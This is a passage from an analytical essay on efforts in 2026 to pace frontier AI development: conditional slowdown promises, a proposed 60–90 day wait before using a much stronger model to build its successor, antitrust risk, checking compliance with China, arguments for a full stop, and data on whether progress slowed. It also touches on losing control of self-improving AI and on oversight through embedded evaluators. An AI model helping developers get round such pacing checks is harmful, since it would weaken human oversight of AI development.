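The evidence can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. Copied practices are easy to see, but any extra speed is harder to detect because it is spread across the whole industry. The candidates in Amodei's recruiting stories may not mean what they say. thezvi suspects that some praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give the companies they turned down a false idea of what matters to recruits.

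### Promises to slow down if others do

A company can avoid the risk of being careful alone by promising to slow down only if its competitors do. This can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, such as the first game. If both companies make this promise and each can see at once whether the other keeps it, either both are careful and get 3 each, or both race and get 0 each. Each company would therefore choose to be careful.

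Slowing down together is very hard in practice. If a company needs six months to find out that its rival is cheating, the rival benefits from cheating for six months. Two companies can also wait for each other indefinitely, each truthfully saying that it will slow down as soon as the other starts. Someone has to set a date for both to start, and a government could do so by law.

With more than two companies, any one of them can undo a promise that depends on everyone. Anthropic's current safety framework has this flaw, since one careless competitor can release the company from its duty to delay. In June a sceptic told Scientific American that Elon Musk "would never slow down". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that three months later, Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of Amodei's call within hours. The endorsements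 removed an excuse for not slowing down, but they did not commit anyone to a particular limit.

### The proposals of 2026

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that if models could fully build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them.

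Employees of several developers published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape it.

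Willison reported 1,324 signatures a few days later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi relayed an early count of 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. These were about 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff, based on rough LinkedIn headcounts. Many signatories were senior, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Musk's company was notably absent. The modest request probably helped attract signatories, since people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to act.

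In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki went further. He wants safety frameworks to develop into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until shared standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary. Three days before the essay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described as a major advance in science, programming and cybersecurity.

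Six days later, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. The first is embedded evaluators. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that such agreements could set checkpoints, so that a model able to break into computers at a certain rate would need specified alignment checks before further development. They could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. The third is an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible.

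In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. Independent testers examine the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Developers meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from getting out of control.

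The comparison makes sense if AI shortens each round of development. If one generation takes 180 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the last, the next three take 90, 45 and about 22 days. Without a wait, the generations soon follow one another almost immediately. If each generation needs its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait limits developers to about four generations a year and a 60-day wait to about six, however fast research becomes. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26.

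The limit would do little while each generation of models still takes many months, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. It also limits how often models improve but not how much each one improves. A company might avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, each too modest to count as "much stronger", so the law would have to measure progress from the last model that completed its wait.

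Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). They may still face resistance from Trump.

### Whether competitors may legally agree

American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, including "naked" limits on output, whose only aim is to restrict production. Courts judge other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that even a good safety argument would probably not make it legal then. The firm expects a judge to take a very different view of an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

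The suspicion has an economic basis. In the game at the start of this section, each company earns 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, and these payoffs leave out the danger. The companies would therefore have a reason to agree to slow down even if AI were perfectly safe, and customers would then get worse models with no gain in safety.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them in a class action of 18 September 2026 of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the suit relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written in an essay that certain conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief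 confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers present Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. Since neither statement set any limit, the companies can answer that they never agreed on a pace.

Officials see little need for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division before him, argued that the law does not prohibit genuine work on safety and security. The agencies' 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks offers a model, but it covers technical warnings and would not clearly cover an agreement on the pace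 of development.

Companies can probably exchange warnings about dangerous behaviour now, but a joint limit on training still carries antitrust risk. Legislation would avoid most of that risk, because each company would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for new rules. Antitrust law is therefore a strong objection to a private pact but not to Amodei's proposed speed limit.

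### China and the problem of checking

A law that binds only American companies leaves out Chinese developers. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing their lead in AI to China, whose freely downloadable models are closing the gap. If each wait under such a law delayed the next generation by a full 90 days, two waits would use up six months, the low end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead.

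Amodei proposes negotiating with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips, so that Chinese developers can't easily use the delay to catch up. He welcomes the US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House set up in September. thezvi supports stricter chip laws and thinks that if China caught up, it would not necessarily push the frontier much further. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

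These replies justify one modest delay better than an open-ended series of delays. If the delays slowed each generation of models, the United States would eventually need either Chinese participation or evidence that export controls were widening its lead over China. China would also have to believe that American companies were complying, and a secret government-approved project in either country could exploit the delay just as easily.

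Checking compliance is easier within a company, where embedded evaluators could do it. To enforce a 90-day wait, they would need records of which model staff used for which job. Dean and Larsen's proposed log of computing jobs would supply many of these records. The evaluators would also need enough technical skill to tell safety research from capabilities research. Between countries, inspectors might have to start with cruder measures, such as how many chips large data centres hold and how much power they draw. "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledges that the world does not yet have the tools, which is a good reason to build them before anyone needs them.

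### Who would write the rules

Critics on the left and right suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly regulation would crush new companies before they could compete. Some smaller technology firms share the worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

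A company with thousands of staff can absorb licences, audits and paperwork more easily than a start-up can. A speed limit on the most capable models would disadvantage start-ups less, because a newcomer with a weaker model would not have to wait and could catch up while the leaders waited. Existing laws such as California's SB 53 already reserve their main duties for large developers.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Courts and published standards would reduce the danger of abuse, but a careless or captured agency is harder to guard against because it might approve everything.

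Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a more concrete reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay. But he says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says he will make his five principles one of his top priorities and that states should largely be free to go further. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Bullock proposes an easy test in which someone writes the bill the essay describes and Anthropic says whether it supports it.

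### The case for a full stop

Some critics want a ban on superintelligence rather than a slowdown. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Sanders compared the situation to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough.

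Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks even "Pacing the Frontier" understates the danger. He argues that the authorities would close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether it would probably collapse. He also thinks security measures and oversight would not help once self-improving AI became much more intelligent than people.

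Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI considers a wait of 60 to 90 days too short and says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic partly supports him, because waits of that length would still allow four to six generations a year. That is probably much faster than developers manage now, and each generation could be a larger step than the last. An agency could extend the wait, but the plan would then depend on that agency's judgement.

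Westover and Sheffield argue that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future. If regulators tried, companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection applies most strongly to the safety thresholds. It applies less to a fixed wait, which holds back every much stronger model, including those that pass their tests.

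A full stop might also be easier to police than pacing. Any large new training run would break the rule, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was "much stronger" or a project was really safety research. But participants would have to give up far more and wait longer for the benefits, and a government that cheated would gain more by doing so. The countries whose participation matters most would therefore be harder to recruit.

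Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. That reason would no longer apply if China and every other capable country stopped too. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause on those terms, and suspects he would not. If thezvi is right, Amodei and Soares disagree less about whether countries can cooperate than about how dangerous AI is.

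## Whether the overall pace of AI development has changed

As of early December 2026, no law or agreement limited the speed of AI development, so any slowdown would have to come from companies' separate commitments and delays. The available measurements show no slowdown. The best public models were improving at least as fast in autumn 2026 as over the previous two years, and progress inside Anthropic and OpenAI seems to have sped up. Models may still have improved less than they would have without any commitments, but that is much harder to determine.

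A change of pace is a lasting change in the rate of improvement. A company that stops for six weeks and then continues as before falls six weeks behind, but its later rate of progress is unchanged. One company can also slow down without slowing the field if a rival sets the next record. A company can even delay a release while its research continues at full speed.

### The latest measurements

| Measure | Up to August 2026 | From September 2026 |
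|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index | 162 in June, rising 14 points a year | 174 in November |
| Length of task that models complete half the time | About 17 hours in April, doubling every 129 days | No newer figure |
| Time between OpenAI's flagship releases | 53 days on average since December 2025 | 56 days, then about 75 |
| Compute used to train the largest models | Growing roughly 2.5- to 5-fold a year | No newer figure |
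| Time between finishing a model and releasing it | No regular figures | At least 97 days for one Anthropic model |
| OpenAI's pre-training loss (lower is better) | Falling 0.022 a year, then 0.156 from February | No separate figure |

Epoch AI's index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale that sets GPT-5 at 150. Using data downloaded on 1 September 2026, Epoch calculated that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. On that trend, a record-setting model in early November would have scored about 168, with a 90% prediction range of 164 to 174. Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, at 174. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it.

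The six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch recalculates the whole scale as it adds models, which can move scores by a few points. The jump may therefore be smaller than it looks, but it is still hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. This measure became less useful in spring 2026, because METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Globaia reports that the task length doubles every 129 days. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives similar estimates of 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland).

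Release dates are the only measure in the table that hints at a slowdown. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's two longest gaps between releases were 77 days and about 75 days. The first ended with GPT-5.6, which the White House held back, and the second included the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The other four gaps averaged 47 days. Customers waited longer for new models, but the high November scores suggest that OpenAI was still making progress.

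Figures for training compute are too rough to show whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down. Globaia reports fivefold growth a year since 2020 but also a doubling every nine months, which is only about 2.5-fold a year.

No developer regularly publishes the time between finishing a model and releasing it, which would show whether research was getting ahead of what the public can see. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic finished training three models in July, August–September and September–October. All three were still unreleased when METR described them on 5 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later, but outsiders can't match the three models' code names to products.

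### OpenAI's pre-training loss

In November, OpenAI published a measure that depends less on releases. The measure is pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. He wants developers to compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards.

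Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in six weeks as it previously did in about 43.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times faster. The calculation uses only 13 models, and the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. If models wrote some of that code, it may be unusually easy for newer models to predict. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the loss a good candidate for one measure among several. A METR researcher he quotes thinks the loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

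### One company and the whole field

METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before applies to one company. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's version of Epoch's index before October 2025, and have gained about 29 a year since. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

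METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case 1.4 is more accurate for the field. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

Epoch's scores give some support to the first explanation. At the end of September 2025, Anthropic's best model scored 146.9, about three points behind GPT-5. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5. So about 3 of the roughly 16 points Anthropic gained brought it level with GPT-5's earlier score.

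The scores of Anthropic's newer unreleased models rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. According to thezvi, someone looking only at the company's public models could argue for that view.

In spring, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. METR later became confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking this properly.

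### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how fast the same industry would have developed AI without its safety commitments. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, it might have reached 2.2 times that rate without its training freeze and summer pause. Alternatively, the repairs it made during those stoppages might have helped it go faster.

Comparing the pace of AI development before and after a commitment can give absurd answers. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledge the following month. The rise of reasoning models explains the acceleration far better than the pledge does, but comparing the two years before the pledge with the two years after might suggest that promising caution had nearly doubled the speed of AI development.

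The effect of safety commitments is also hard to isolate by comparing companies. Anthropic has made more safety commitments than most developers and has recently improved its models faster than most, but it also differs from them in funding, staff and research strategy. Its commitments may also have influenced its rivals, so the rivals' progress is not reliable evidence of what would have happened without those commitments.

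Most of the delays are also too recent to judge. Anthropic's postponement of pre-training can affect only models that come out in 2027.

A developer could provide better evidence by giving an embedded evaluator its training schedule before deciding on a delay. The evaluator could then compare the planned dates with the actual ones and check how the company used its chips and staff in between. This would measure how much the delay directly set back the company, though not how rivals reacted. Little such evidence exists so far. According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions on it.

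### What a delay does to a growing measure

Suppose a company's models double the length of task they can complete every 129 days, and all its progress stops for six weeks:

share of the expected level = 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

2^(−42 ÷ 129) ≈ 0.80

The company ends up at about 80% of the level it would otherwise have reached, or 79% if the doubling time is exactly four months. Its model could complete tasks of about 13.5 hours instead of 17. Growth then resumes at the old rate, so the company reaches 17 hours six weeks late and stays six weeks behind its original schedule unless it speeds up.

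A six-week delay would be very hard to detect in public data. On Epoch's index, six weeks of progress at the earlier rate is about 1.6 points, while the 90% prediction range for early December is nearly 10 points wide. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning twice, for 25 days in total. These stops did not halt all progress at the company, but even if they had, they would have reduced its gain on the index by only about one point.

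A wait that a company repeats for every model slows growth itself. Anthropic released its flagship Opus models an average of about 60 days apart between November 2025 and July 2026. Adding its 14-day wait to each interval would lengthen the cycle by about 23%. Three such waits would take as much time as one six-week delay, and over two years the company would complete about 10 cycles instead of 12.

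That is the most the wait could slow Anthropic down if it keeps to the same cycle, because staff can do other useful work in the meantime. If they lose only a quarter of their normal progress, the wait adds three and a half days and makes the cycle about 6% longer. If they would have needed two weeks to prepare the next run anyway, the wait causes no delay.

### AI's growing part in AI research

AI models are doing more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic divided its model development into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each it did. The share of tasks that Claude led, with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and no task was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched Anthropic staff's exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI quadrupled between mid-August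 and November.

These figures measure activity rather than progress. Anthropic staff who used its most capable in-house model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, yet METR estimates that the company's overall progress only doubled. In a report on AI use in May, METR (2026) also warned that people's estimates of their own productivity may not match reality. Participants in its early-2025 study had overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points.

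METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below 2x in its public August report but acknowledged in the private version that it could plausibly be higher.

OpenAI attributes the faster fall in its pre-training loss mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But Pachocki thinks AI could produce a surge of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases.

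If these speed-ups are real, they are much larger than any delay so far. Suppose a company works at twice its old rate but stops for eight weeks in a year. In the other 44 weeks it makes as much progress as it used to make in 88, or about 1.7 times its old yearly total. It would have to stop for 26 weeks to bring its progress back down to the old yearly total.

### Investment, rivals and sales

Growing investment can also make up for compute that a company moves to safety. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year. At that rate, a company that moved a tenth of its research compute to safety would replace it in less than four weeks.

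Rivals kept releasing models too. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, within a month of Amodei's call for a slowdown. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* said the industry's product releases that week "did not look like a pause". In November, Google released two more models, Hydrogen and Neon, and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4 Max.

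Chinese developers were close enough behind that American delays could let them catch up. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level OpenAI had passed in March. A lead of about four months would outlast one six-week delay, but three such delays would erase it.

Safety work may even speed a company up by making its models easier to sell. Filters against hacking let Anthropic sell Fable 5 while still restricting Mythos Preview, and better alignment might have saved OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

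No study appears to have measured this effect. A researcher would have to separate customers who chose a model because it was safer from those who chose it because it was better or cheaper. Haiku 5.5, for example, costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5. Todd observed in spring that Anthropic seemed to be driving faster growth in the industry's revenue, but demand for its programming tools could explain this at least as well as its reputation for safety. Safety spending could therefore speed up or slow down development overall, depending on the project.

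### Forecasts with and without a slowdown

No published study appears to estimate how much existing commitments have together delayed AI development. Gan's estimate of a delay of nearly two months applies only to a developer that moves compute from capabilities research to safety, and it depends on assumed rates of progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, estimates that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all six forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with this technology would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. The forecasters' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

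If the milestone arrives later than the group expects, that won't prove safety commitments caused the delay. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. Errors of that size could easily hide the effect of a six-week pause.

The group's forecasts also depend on whether the recent acceleration was a single jump or a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next. If it was a jump and the new pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate. If it is a loop, the group's model gives four to five years. According to Globaia, writers at the publication Scheme expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027 if one larger training run caused the jump and the true speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

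A six-week stop would delay later milestones by six weeks in either case, provided that rivals also stopped and nobody used the time to prepare a faster restart. But it would prevent much more progress in a loop. At twice the old pace, six weeks would bring as much progress as 12 weeks used to, while at 4.5 times the old pace it would bring as much as about six months did.

The same group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a much longer delay, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, so the ten-year delay is part of the plan rather than an estimate of what such a policy would achieve. The scenario also depends on the two governments acting together, and no company's commitment can substitute for that.
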